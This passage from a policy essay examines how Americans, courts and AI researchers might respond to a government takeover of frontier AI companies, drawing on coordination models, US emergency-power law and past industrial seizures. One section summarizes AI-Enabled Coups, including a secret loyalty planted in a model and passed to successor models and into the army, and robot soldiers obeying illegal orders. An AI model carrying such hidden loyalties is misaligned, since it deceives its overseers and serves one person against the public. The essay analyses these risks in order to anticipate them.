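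Americans wouldn't all start from the same beliefs, which changes the result. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, found that the outcome is unique when people openly disagree enough about how strong the government is. A standard deviation of about 0.4 in their starting beliefs, on the scale used for θ, is enough, however good or bad their private information. When many people are sure the government will stand and many others are sure it will fall, few moderates remain whose decisions depend on guessing what everyone else will do. A polarized country would be more predictable in this model, though not necessarily more peaceful. Kuhle also found that a very precise public signal can make the outcome unique, so openness need not be destabilizing.

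The opposition would send messages too. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), a government and an opposition leader both know how strong the government is and can spend money to shift citizens' impressions of that strength. A government on the brink of collapse does best to save its money, while the opposition spends more when citizens have precise information and little to lose by attacking. The citizens in this model take every message at face value, but many Americans would discount what either side told them about AI.

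A failed revolt makes further attacks less attractive until new information arrives, because everyone has learned that the government was strong enough to survive. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that a government's underlying strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts. For example, a government that survived the first week of protests over an AI takeover might have months of calm, then face a second wave after someone leaked a damaging memo.

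These models explain little about the lone arsonist, who has a threshold of zero and will act whether or not anyone else joins in.

### Whose cooperation a takeover needs

In the simplest global game, all citizens count equally. Kuran's model is more realistic here because it gives people different weights, so that a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote village. If a government took over AI, the weights would depend on what it wanted to do.

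To shut a model down, the government would need some officials to draw up the order, some soldiers or federal agents to enforce it, and someone who knows which machines to turn off. To run the model for its own purposes, it would also need the operators who keep the chips powered and cooled, though it could probably train replacements or hire them from another company. To build a better model, it would need researchers, who are the hardest to replace because much of what they know is skill and judgment that nobody has written down.

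Soldiers and officials can stop a takeover at the start, and researchers can undermine it later. Levi's work on contingent consent suggests that all of them would be more likely to refuse if they thought the government had broken its promises. Their choices would also depend on what they expected one another to do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. This is a coordination game in which everyone has settled on the peaceful outcome. An officer could more safely refuse a plainly illegal order to seize a company if the other officers were sure to refuse it too.

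### Peaceful and violent campaigns

The best-known evidence on mass resistance is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argued that peaceful campaigns attract more people because taking part is less dangerous and most people find it easier to justify morally. Soldiers and officials may also change sides if their friends and relatives are in the crowd, which is more likely when the crowd is large and varied.

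People may choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, which would exaggerate the difference in success rates between peaceful and violent campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for features of the governments involved, but statistics can't fully rule this out. The line between the two categories is also blurred. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns for democracy had included stone-throwing, arson or riots. A mostly peaceful movement against an AI takeover could likewise do a lot of damage to data centers.

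Chenoweth later popularized the "3.5% rule", the observation that no government had survived a campaign in which 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be roughly 12 million people. In 2020, Chenoweth cautioned that campaigns in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 had failed despite passing 3.5%, with more than 6% of the population taking part in Bahrain. Most successful nonviolent campaigns had never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth called the figure a rule of thumb about the past, and thought that organization, leadership and momentum probably mattered about as much as size. Success had also become rarer, with about a third of nonviolent revolutions and less than a tenth of violent ones succeeding in the 2010s.

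The campaigns in this research tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Opponents of an AI takeover might want only to reverse one decision, which could take far fewer than 12 million people if they included the right few hundred. The research suggests that opponents who thought clearly about their chances of success would mostly avoid violence. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who attack data centers may not be thinking about their chances, and the studies excluded campaigns too small to count as mass movements.

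### Could resignations hollow out a seized company?

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blogger writing as jhallard argues that coercion could leave the government with a company no longer worth having. The blogger, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, says success there depends on luck, judgment and particular combinations of people. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals on enormous pay packages and still did not regain its place among the leaders. Many key researchers are already so rich that more money would not persuade them to stay.

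The essay describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. Staff comply, but they stop working late, write memos to protect themselves and take twice as long as usual. Within a month, three or four senior people leave, probably starting with those who research alignment (how to make AI behave as intended). Their departure forces reorganizations, and investors begin to worry about political risk. The company then struggles to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and requires security clearances, which slow the work further. Customers gradually leave, and the company loses the usage data that had helped it train better models. By the end, the company is under government control and no longer at the frontier.

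Each of these steps is plausible, but the scenario is invented and combines many things going wrong. It also involves only one company, so staff are free to move to a competitor. If the government took over every leading American developer, their researchers would have to move abroad, leave the field or stay. Some would stay out of patriotism, or because the government had the most computing power. Others would have little choice. The essay itself points out that many researchers depend on visas, which the government could speed up or hold back.

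The effect of resignations would also depend on the government's goal. The essay estimates that a seized model would fall behind the best private ones within three months, which would be a serious problem for a government trying to stay ahead of China. A government trying to slow AI down might not mind the lag, but would worry more about where the researchers went, since a team that left in anger could start again in another country.

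The author's main reservation is that developers are trying to automate their own research. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much easier to control, because governments know how to pressure executives. A government might wait for that automation, so the threat of resignation may work best in the next few years.

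### When rulers no longer need people

Automation could weaken soldiers and officials in the same way. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI that outperformed human experts and could control robots would remove that limit. A leader could replace people with systems loyal to one person, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

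In one scenario in the paper, illegal force is used without anyone having planned a coup. The military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some of the robots obey when the head of state gives an illegal order. In another scenario, the head of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty that passes from each generation of AI to the next until it reaches the army. The paper argues that a government would make this easier by merging the leading companies into one project, because no outsider would have AI good enough to check the project's work. The person who ended up in charge might not be the president who ordered the merger.

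In the global game, this amounts to pushing θ above 1. An attack would then fail even if every citizen joined it, so nobody would have a reason to try, however much they hated the government, and peace would no longer be a sign of consent. Kuran had already given reasons to doubt that silence means support, but under the Shah enough people could still act on their hidden views once they saw others doing so. Citizens facing an automated army could all discover that they agreed and still be unable to overthrow the government.

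The paper acknowledges the obvious objection that no such AI exists. It adds that full automation won't happen overnight, that armies will be cautious, and that it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing. Public scrutiny should also push developers to make military systems obey the law rather than one person. If so, a robot might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened recruit would. The plan could also fail because the AI was not really loyal to anyone, but that would be bad too.

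One reply is that a ruler would not have to automate everything. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Granovetter's example suggests that a ruler could do even less, replacing only the few officers and engineers most likely to refuse first. The others might then never refuse, because they would not see enough people doing so. This is less certain in a large organization, where Macy and Evtushenko's results suggest that someone may act unexpectedly, but that would be less likely in a small command staff.

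People would keep some leverage during the changeover because somebody has to build, install and test the machines that will replace them. But they would have to use it early, when each new system could still look like a sensible way to save money or soldiers' lives and anyone who resigned over it might seem paranoid.

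## What the law lets an executive seize

American presidents have no general power to seize a company, even during a war. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, after Harry Truman took over most of the steel industry while US troops were fighting in Korea. But several laws let presidents give orders to private companies, and an AI company could have trouble refusing some of those orders.

### The steel seizure of 1952

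At the end of 1951, the United Steelworkers of America wanted higher wages. The steel companies refused to raise wages unless the government, which was controlling prices during the Korean War, let them charge more for steel. In March 1952 a federal wage board largely backed the union. The companies still refused, and the union called a strike for April 9.

A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman announced on radio and television that the government would take over most of the country's steel mills. He argued that a shutdown would endanger the troops in Korea. In Executive Order 10340, he directed his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to run the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing their mills on the government's behalf, and the workers stayed at their jobs. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and invited it to choose a different course,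 but Congress neither approved nor stopped the seizure.

Truman had passed over two procedures Congress had created. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have sought a court order halting the strike for 80 days. But he had vetoed that law, and the union had already postponed its strike for longer than that. The Defense Production Act at the time let the government requisition property, but his lawyers called the procedure too slow and cumbersome. They relied instead on powers they thought the Constitution gave every president.

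The owners sued. Holmes Baldridge, arguing for the government, told District Judge David Pine that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. This caused an uproar, as did Truman's failure to rule out seizing newspapers and radio stations when a reporter asked. Pine ruled for the owners on April 29, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court could consider the case.

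On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants during labor disputes. The other five justices in the majority each wrote a separate opinion, and some left room for presidents to act in an emergency if Congress had been silent. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the dissenters, stressed the war and listed earlier presidents who had acted first and gone to Congress afterward.

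Truman returned the mills at once. The steelworkers walked out within hours and stayed out for 53 days, until the companies agreed to a raise and the government let them increase their prices.

More Americans opposed the seizure than supported it, and many newspapers attacked Truman, whose approval rating had fallen to 22% in a Gallup poll that February. William Rehnquist, who was a Supreme Court clerk that year and later became chief justice, thought the turn in public opinion had influenced the ruling. The owners fought the seizure in court and on television rather than by force. They had good reasons to be patient, since they were still running their mills and nobody expected the government to keep them for long. The founders of a seized AI company might not be allowed to keep running it, and might have no reason to expect it back soon.

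### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on the one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had defended Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory when he was attorney general in 1941. Jackson sorted presidential actions according to what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorized an action, even by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
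2. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If the action goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can then rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set up other procedures and Truman had ignored them. A court categorizing an order to an AI company would likewise start with what Congress had already authorized.

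### The Defense Production Act

Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not seized the steel mills under the Defense Production Act, though Evan Ward, a Pentagon official, calls the seizure the act's most famous use in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (2025). Truman could have tried Title II, which let presidents requisition property for national defense. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the titles on wage and price controls and on labor disputes, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The act therefore now gives a president less power to take a company's property than it gave Truman.

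Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. Someone who willfully disobeys can face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a leading AI company, but its executives would probably care about the prison term.

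Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies. Trump invoked it for oil production and refining in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A president could use it to help pay for data centers, but companies could turn the money down. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute criticizes presidents of both parties for making the act a general tool for subsidizing favored industries, under an ever wider definition of national defense.

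Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, a power Biden used for his AI reporting rules. It also authorizes the review of foreign investments and allows voluntary agreements between competitors. In June 2026 Trump used it to let munitions makers cooperate in ways that might otherwise look anticompetitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. A similar agreement might let AI developers share safety research, or even merge their efforts as Aschenbrenner predicted, but the government couldn't use Title VII to make them join.

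Most of these powers are temporary. The latest extension, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026), moved their expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed it on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In early December, the main powers a president might use against an AI company were therefore due to lapse within days unless Congress acted. They had lapsed before, in October and November 2025 and for about ten months in 1990 and 1991. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse.

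In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 to approve a bill that would renew the act for five years and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would only weakly limit a determined president, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

The military draft law still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. But this power covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for military or atomic use, and a court might not accept that a commercial AI model qualifies.

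### What the act could force an AI company to do

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, analyzes what it could demand. The government's strongest claim is to priority access, which means it can get the same product as other customers before they do, as it regularly does when it buys software.

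It is less clear that the government could force Anthropic to supply its model, Claude, without contractual limits on uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could argue that the model would be the same and only the terms of sale would change. It could also cite its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Commerce Department rules usually let companies reject orders for things they don't supply or from buyers who won't accept their normal terms, but the department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, though the government has hardly used that power since the Korean War.

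Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could cite the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology, but the act doesn't clearly require companies to make things they don't already make. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression and that the First Amendment prevents the government from dictating it. Courts have not settled that question.

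A company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest, to avoid prosecution, and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. But the threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, defense officials reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board into bringing him back. The act doesn't clearly let a president choose a company's chief executive, but an official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* suggested that the government could make Nvidia shift production to military work. The Pentagon denied that the conversations had happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

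CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has argued that the allocation power might suit a real emergency, such as a rival nation's AI breakthrough. It wanted policymakers to debate such uses beforehand so that they could fix gaps in the law.

### Emergency powers and the Supreme Court

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president can freeze foreign property but can confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack. The act could help a government cut off an AI company's foreign investors or customers, but it is a poor basis for taking over an American-owned company.

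The Supreme Court narrowed this law on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had cited its power to "regulate" imports when he imposed tariffs, but the justices ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize them, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

The case also involved the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, and suggested that courts should be skeptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take over Congress's powers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). But only three justices relied on the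 doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (2026). The three Democratic appointees in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had argued against using the doctrine in national security cases in his separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 case about telephone subsidies.

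An AI company could therefore find six justices willing to read an emergency law narrowly, though not necessarily for the same reason. The Defense Production Act is also harder to read narrowly, since Congress plainly meant it to compel companies to do some things. Ward still thinks that large orders under the act would invite lawsuits. He notes that in the 2023 student loan case, the Court called the significance of a program costing roughly $500 billion "staggering", and that an earlier program costing about a tenth as much had also triggered the major questions doctrine. Taking over a leading AI developer could easily cost more than the earlier program. Ward worries that years of litigation would ruin a military mobilization, though the steel case took just 55 days from Truman's order to the Supreme Court's ruling.

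The executive can also use export law, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. The Atlantic Council, in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, calls export law a poor fit for shutting off a whole AI service, because export controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon.

### Laws that keep knowledge secret

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order inventors to keep an invention described in a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. The orders last up to a year, but officials can renew them, and inventors can claim compensation. An AI company can avoid most of these restrictions by not applying for a patent, and developers already protect many of their best methods as trade secrets.

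The Atomic Energy Act goes further, treating information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out at home. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

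The act might let the government control an AI model that could produce a workable bomb design, though it is unclear whether the model's weights would themselves count as restricted data. The act wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous because it could write computer viruses or deceive its developers. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. It did something more drastic in 1946, when it created a government monopoly on the fuel for atomic bombs, which presidents could not lawfully have done by themselves.

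### Four orders to an AI company

If a president orders an AI company to serve the military first while Title I is in force, the order falls into Jackson's first category. The company could dispute details, such as whether the government needed so much computing power, but it would probably lose.

An order to remove usage limits would fall into Jackson's first category if judges accepted that the government was asking for the same model on different terms, and into the second or third if they decided it was demanding a new product. The categories can't settle this question, because the dispute is about what Congress authorized.

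An order to stop training a dangerous model is probably in the second category. The closest thing to congressional authorization is the power to allocate scarce materials, which the Truman administration used to divert metals from civilian goods. But a president who invoked it would have to claim that chips were scarce when the real worry was that the model was dangerous. If Congress had already rejected a law allowing such a halt, the order would look more like the steel seizure. A halt of a few days while Congress met would be much easier to defend than one that lasted until the next election.

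Seizing the company's weights and staff would most likely fall into the third category. Congress let the general requisition power expire and left only narrower ones. As for the staff, the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. Courts allow a military draft, but the power to draft people expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it.

### Paying for a takeover

Even if Congress authorized a takeover, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation" for property it took for public use. Courts usually award what a willing buyer would have paid, and they normally ignore any fall in value that the government's own project caused, so a president couldn't threaten to seize a company and then buy it at the reduced price. For a leading AI developer, compensation could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

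Copying the weights might also count as a taking, even if the company kept its own copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and they lose much of their value once someone else has them. Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies without payment would therefore conflict with the Constitution as courts now read it. Senator Sanders's proposed tax on shares might avoid the problem if judges accepted that it was a tax.

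The government often owes nothing when it stops a harmful activity. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to ban brewing without compensating a brewer whose business was ruined. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court decided that the government did not have to pay for oil terminals the US Army blew up in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese, though the Army did pay for the fuel it had used. Destroying the terminals resembles Locke's example of pulling down a house to stop a fire. Deleting a dangerous model could cost taxpayers much less than seizing it for military use, though its owners would surely sue either way.

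### When the company agrees

The government's stake in Intel did not raise the same legal problem as the steel seizure, because Intel consented. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains how the deal worked. Congress had funded grants for companies that built chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department sped up payments to Intel and released it from many of its grant obligations in exchange for the shares. This arguably went against the spirit of the grant law, which was meant to get factories built, but the law neither authorized nor prohibited taking shares.

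The government's biggest advantage was that Intel had no reason to sue. Shareholders or competitors might try, but they would face procedural hurdles. A majority stake would be riskier for the government, because a 1945 law requires agencies to have specific authorization before acquiring corporations to act on their behalf. Benjamin Press argues in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (2026) that officials have never stated a legal basis for the Pentagon's stakes in its suppliers and that the likely justifications fail. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would keep stakes acquired under the act below 15% and require the government to sell them as soon as commercially feasible.

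An AI company might still agree to such a deal only to avoid something worse, without getting its arguments heard in public as the steel owners did.

### Britain and China

British ministers have broader emergency powers than American presidents. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations to deal with a serious threat to human welfare, the environment or national security. These can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, but they cannot ban strikes. Ministers must show that the measures are necessary and proportionate, and courts can review them under human rights law. The regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

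A British government with a secure majority may not need emergency regulations, because it can change the law quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament returned from its Easter break to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day. Ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, would let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold. The act left Jingye as the owner but let ministers direct the company to keep the furnaces running and, if it refused, send in officials, by force if necessary. Truman had wanted similar power over steel companies, but he couldn't count on Congress to vote for it.

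The Chinese state has less need to seize AI companies because it already has many ways to influence them. The Communist Party has cells inside large private companies. State bodies hold "golden shares" of about 1% in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and these can come with a board seat. Developers must submit public chatbots for security review, and the intelligence law requires organizations to help with state intelligence work. Companies can bargain with officials, but they can't expect an independent court to overrule the party's leaders on a matter of national security, so the lack of lawsuits in China is weak evidence that AI companies accept the state's control.

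### Does the law give way in a crisis?

Some people think none of these limits would matter if officials were frightened enough, and there is some evidence for this. In *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it repudiated only in 2018. Pressure for presidential action on AI is also growing. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of leading AI developers is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

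The steel case is good evidence on the other side, since the Court ruled against a president during a war and he obeyed the same day. The tariff ruling also went against a president who had declared an emergency. But neither case was a very hard test, because nobody thought that returning the mills or ending the tariffs might kill millions of people within a week. A judge who heard secret evidence that an AI model could kill that many people that quickly might let a president keep control of it while the case continued, as the appeals court did with the steel mills.

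A court that blocked a seizure too slowly could do as much damage as one that deferred to the executive. Truman could return the steel mills in much the same condition as he found them, but a government that held an AI company for 55 days could copy its model weights. Judges could order the government to delete the copies, but would struggle to check that it had.

Congress might also change the law so that a president would not have to break it. It passed the original Defense Production Act within eleven weeks of North Korea's invasion of South Korea. So Herd's prediction that legislators would quickly grant any missing powers is plausible, though the long arguments over renewing the act suggest that they would first have to be seriously alarmed.

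Legality also doesn't reliably predict whether people would resist. Managers and workers kept the mills running for eight weeks under an order that turned out to be unlawful, and the long strike began only after the Court had ruled. Canada's conscription law was valid, but many people in Quebec still fought it. An AI company's lawyers could tell its staff whether they had to obey a president's order, but staff might still obey an unlawful order out of fear or patriotism, or refuse a lawful one they thought was wrong.

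## How past seizures of industry were received

Governments took over industries many times in the twentieth century, in war and in peace, and public reactions varied widely. Most Americans accepted federal control of the railroads during the First World War. In Chile, a series of nationalizations in the early 1970s contributed to a crisis that ended in a military coup. Six cases suggest some reasons why reactions differed, though none closely resembles a takeover of AI. The American monopoly on nuclear material, which people often cite as a model, is a poor match in several ways.

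### American railroads, 1917–1920

In November 1917, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars were stuck at East Coast ports, and ships bound for the war in Europe were waiting for coal. The railroad companies had tried to coordinate voluntarily and failed. On December 26, President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take control of nearly all the country's railroads on December 28, under a 1916 law that let presidents take over transportation in wartime.

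In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson (1917) publicly explained why he had taken control of the railroads. He praised the railroad executives' patiotism but pointed out that some companies had lost money by cooperating, and that a voluntary committee had no power to fix this. He promised owners an annual income equal to their average over the previous three years. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo took charge and appointed experienced railroad managers under him (Michael Martorelli, Financial History, 2024).

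The administration's bill would have let federal control of the railroads last until Congress ended it, according to a January 1918 report in Utah Digital Newspapers. Congress insisted on a deadline, and the Federal Control Act of March 1918 required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of the peace treaty. The act also stated that, as an emergency law, it implied nothing about future policy.

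Most managers, shippers, union leaders and ordinary citizens put up with the inconvenience of federal railroad control until the armistice in November 1918, according to Financial History. Patriotic spirit then faded. The economist Frank Dixon described the resistance in *Railroads and Government* (1922). Several states fought in court against federal control of rates within their borders, until the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government in June 1919. Railroad workers had won raises that cost about $965 million a year, but prices kept climbing, and some workers went on strike without their unions' approval. Passengers could write to a complaints bureau, which once restored shredded wheat to a dining-car menu after a traveler complained. Tyler's work on fair procedures suggests that such a bureau is more useful than it sounds.

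McAdoo wanted five more years of federal control of the railroads, to see how a unified system worked in peacetime. "The public would have none of it," Dixon wrote, because people were impatient to return to normal and found federal control arbitrary. Dixon doubted that private owners would have done much better in the year after the armistice. The public therefore seems to have turned against federal control more because it had outlasted its purpose than because it had failed. But in a referendum of railroad workers, 306,720 of 308,186 voted to keep the railroads under the government, according to Railroad Workers United, a group that campaigns for public ownership.

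The government returned the railroads on March 1, 1920. Dixon thought that after another five years the companies might never have been able to separate, because their equipment would have been scattered and their debts to the government too large. If a government merged several AI companies' research teams and pooled their models, the companies could become that hard to separate within months.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944

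Sewell Avery, chairman of the giant mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward, detested unions and refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes. In April 1944 the union at the company's main Chicago warehouse went on strike. President Franklin Roosevelt asked the strikers to return to work and the company to honor its old contract until an election determined whether the workers still supported the union. He later said that the workers had complied and the company had not.

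On April 25, Roosevelt (1944), in *Executive Order 9438*, directed the commerce secretary to take over Montgomery Ward's Chicago facilities because the dispute threatened the war effort. A 1943 law let him seize plants that produced materials useful in the war, but it was debatable whether this covered a retailer. According to Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Attorney General Francis Biddle claimed that the Constitution would have allowed the seizure anyway. Biddle also pointed out that the company had called itself essential to the war when it wanted scarce supplies. The company kept its ownership, so the government didn't have to buy anything. In a case about a coal mine that the government had taken over in 1943, the Supreme Court later ruled that the owner was entitled to about $2,200 in compensation for losses the government had caused by raising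 wages.

Avery refused to leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out. A photograph of the chairman being carried with his arms folded appeared on front pages across the country. A Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and both houses of Congress investigated. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had begged Roosevelt not to use soldiers to sell women's underwear. The government gave up control in less than two weeks, and Avery kept running most of the business by telephone during that time. A government that took over an AI company would have to cut off its executives' remote access, or they might keep running the models in a similar way.

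When workers at four Detroit stores went on strike that December, the government seized company property again. Roosevelt gave a more convincing reason this time in a statement published by The American Presidency Project: workers in nearby war plants might join the strike. Company officials responded with what The Bend Bulletin (1945) called "passive resistance". When the Army left in October 1945, Avery promptly canceled the union rules it had enforced, according to Time's *Experiment Querulous*.

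The US government seized companies more than four dozen times in labor disputes during the Second World War, and the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* says Americans "broadly tolerated" such takeovers. Montgomery Ward was an exception, probably because people could see why an army needed trains and aircraft parts but not why it needed a department store. Sympathy for the owner also contributed. A pro-union account held by the Minnesota Historical Society complains that nobody had objected when Roosevelt used the same law against striking coal miners. An AI company could look like either a military necessity or an ordinary consumer business, so a president who seized one would have to explain why a product that people use for homework and recipes had become a military matter.

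### The American nuclear monopoly, 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the United States (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of the plants that made it. The Senate passed its bill unanimously, and the House passed its version by 265 votes to 79. The act had no expiry date. It promised just compensation for any material or patents the government took from private owners, but the government had little to pay for because it had financed nearly all of the atomic program.

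The public knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, most without knowing what they were making. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed in 1943 not to look into it. When Congress debated who should control atomic technology, the public had already seen what it could do.

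The main fight was over which part of the government would be in charge. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that many of the project's scientists thought would give the military too much power. They could also be imprisoned under it for up to ten years for breaking secrecy rules. The scientists formed associations, lobbied Congress and gave interviews, and the bill stalled. During the war, families in Tennessee and Washington State had also objected to the Army taking their farms for the project's plants. Some had only weeks to leave. Many thought the government had paid too little, and some went to court.

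Almost nobody lost anything when Congress created a state monopoly on the atomic bomb, because there were no shareholders, rival companies or customers. People who want a state AI project like this precedent because a state monopoly on a frightening technology provoked no revolt. But a takeover of AI would immediately affect investors, staff and people who use the models at work every day. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers knew at once.

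The timing was different too, because Congress legislated after two cities had been destroyed, when nobody needed persuading that the danger was real. A government that wanted to take over AI before a catastrophe would have to convince people of a danger they hadn't seen. That is harder, but it would give the public a chance to debate the matter first, which Americans never had with the decision to build the bomb. A secret AI project on the same scale would be hard to hide now that companies advertise the technology, and if it were exposed, the government would have to explain both the project and the concealment.

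Fissile material is also easier to monopolize than a model's weights. It is physical, rare and extremely expensive to produce, whereas someone can copy weights onto a few hard drives. Advanced chips and large data centers are more like uranium plants, since they are costly and hard to hide. A government might therefore monopolize the training of the largest models but have much more trouble recovering a model that had already leaked.

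Once companies wanted to produce nuclear power, Congress loosened the government's monopoly, letting them build reactors from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964. Congress did this to encourage a new industry rather than in response to resistance, but it suggests that a complete monopoly is awkward to maintain alongside a commercial industry, which AI already has. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and in the 1960s critics increasingly accused it of being too lax. Congress abolished it in 1974. A state that owned the leading AI project and also judged whether it was safe would invite the same accusation.

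The scientists' campaign is more encouraging. A few thousand people with rare expertise, many of whom had worked under strict military secrecy, helped change the terms of government control without violence. They could do so because the war was over and Congress had not yet settled those terms. AI researchers might have much less influence if they learned of a takeover only on the night it happened.

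### British coal, 1947

The British government took over about 950 coal mines from some 800 companies on January 1, 1947. It had a strong claim to popular consent because the Labour Party had promised to nationalize coal in its 1945 manifesto and won the election by a landslide. Parliament passed the Coal Industry Nationalisation Act in July 1946. The state already owned the coal in the ground, which it had bought for about £66 million under a 1938 law passed by a Conservative-dominated Parliament. That law had left the mining companies in private hands.

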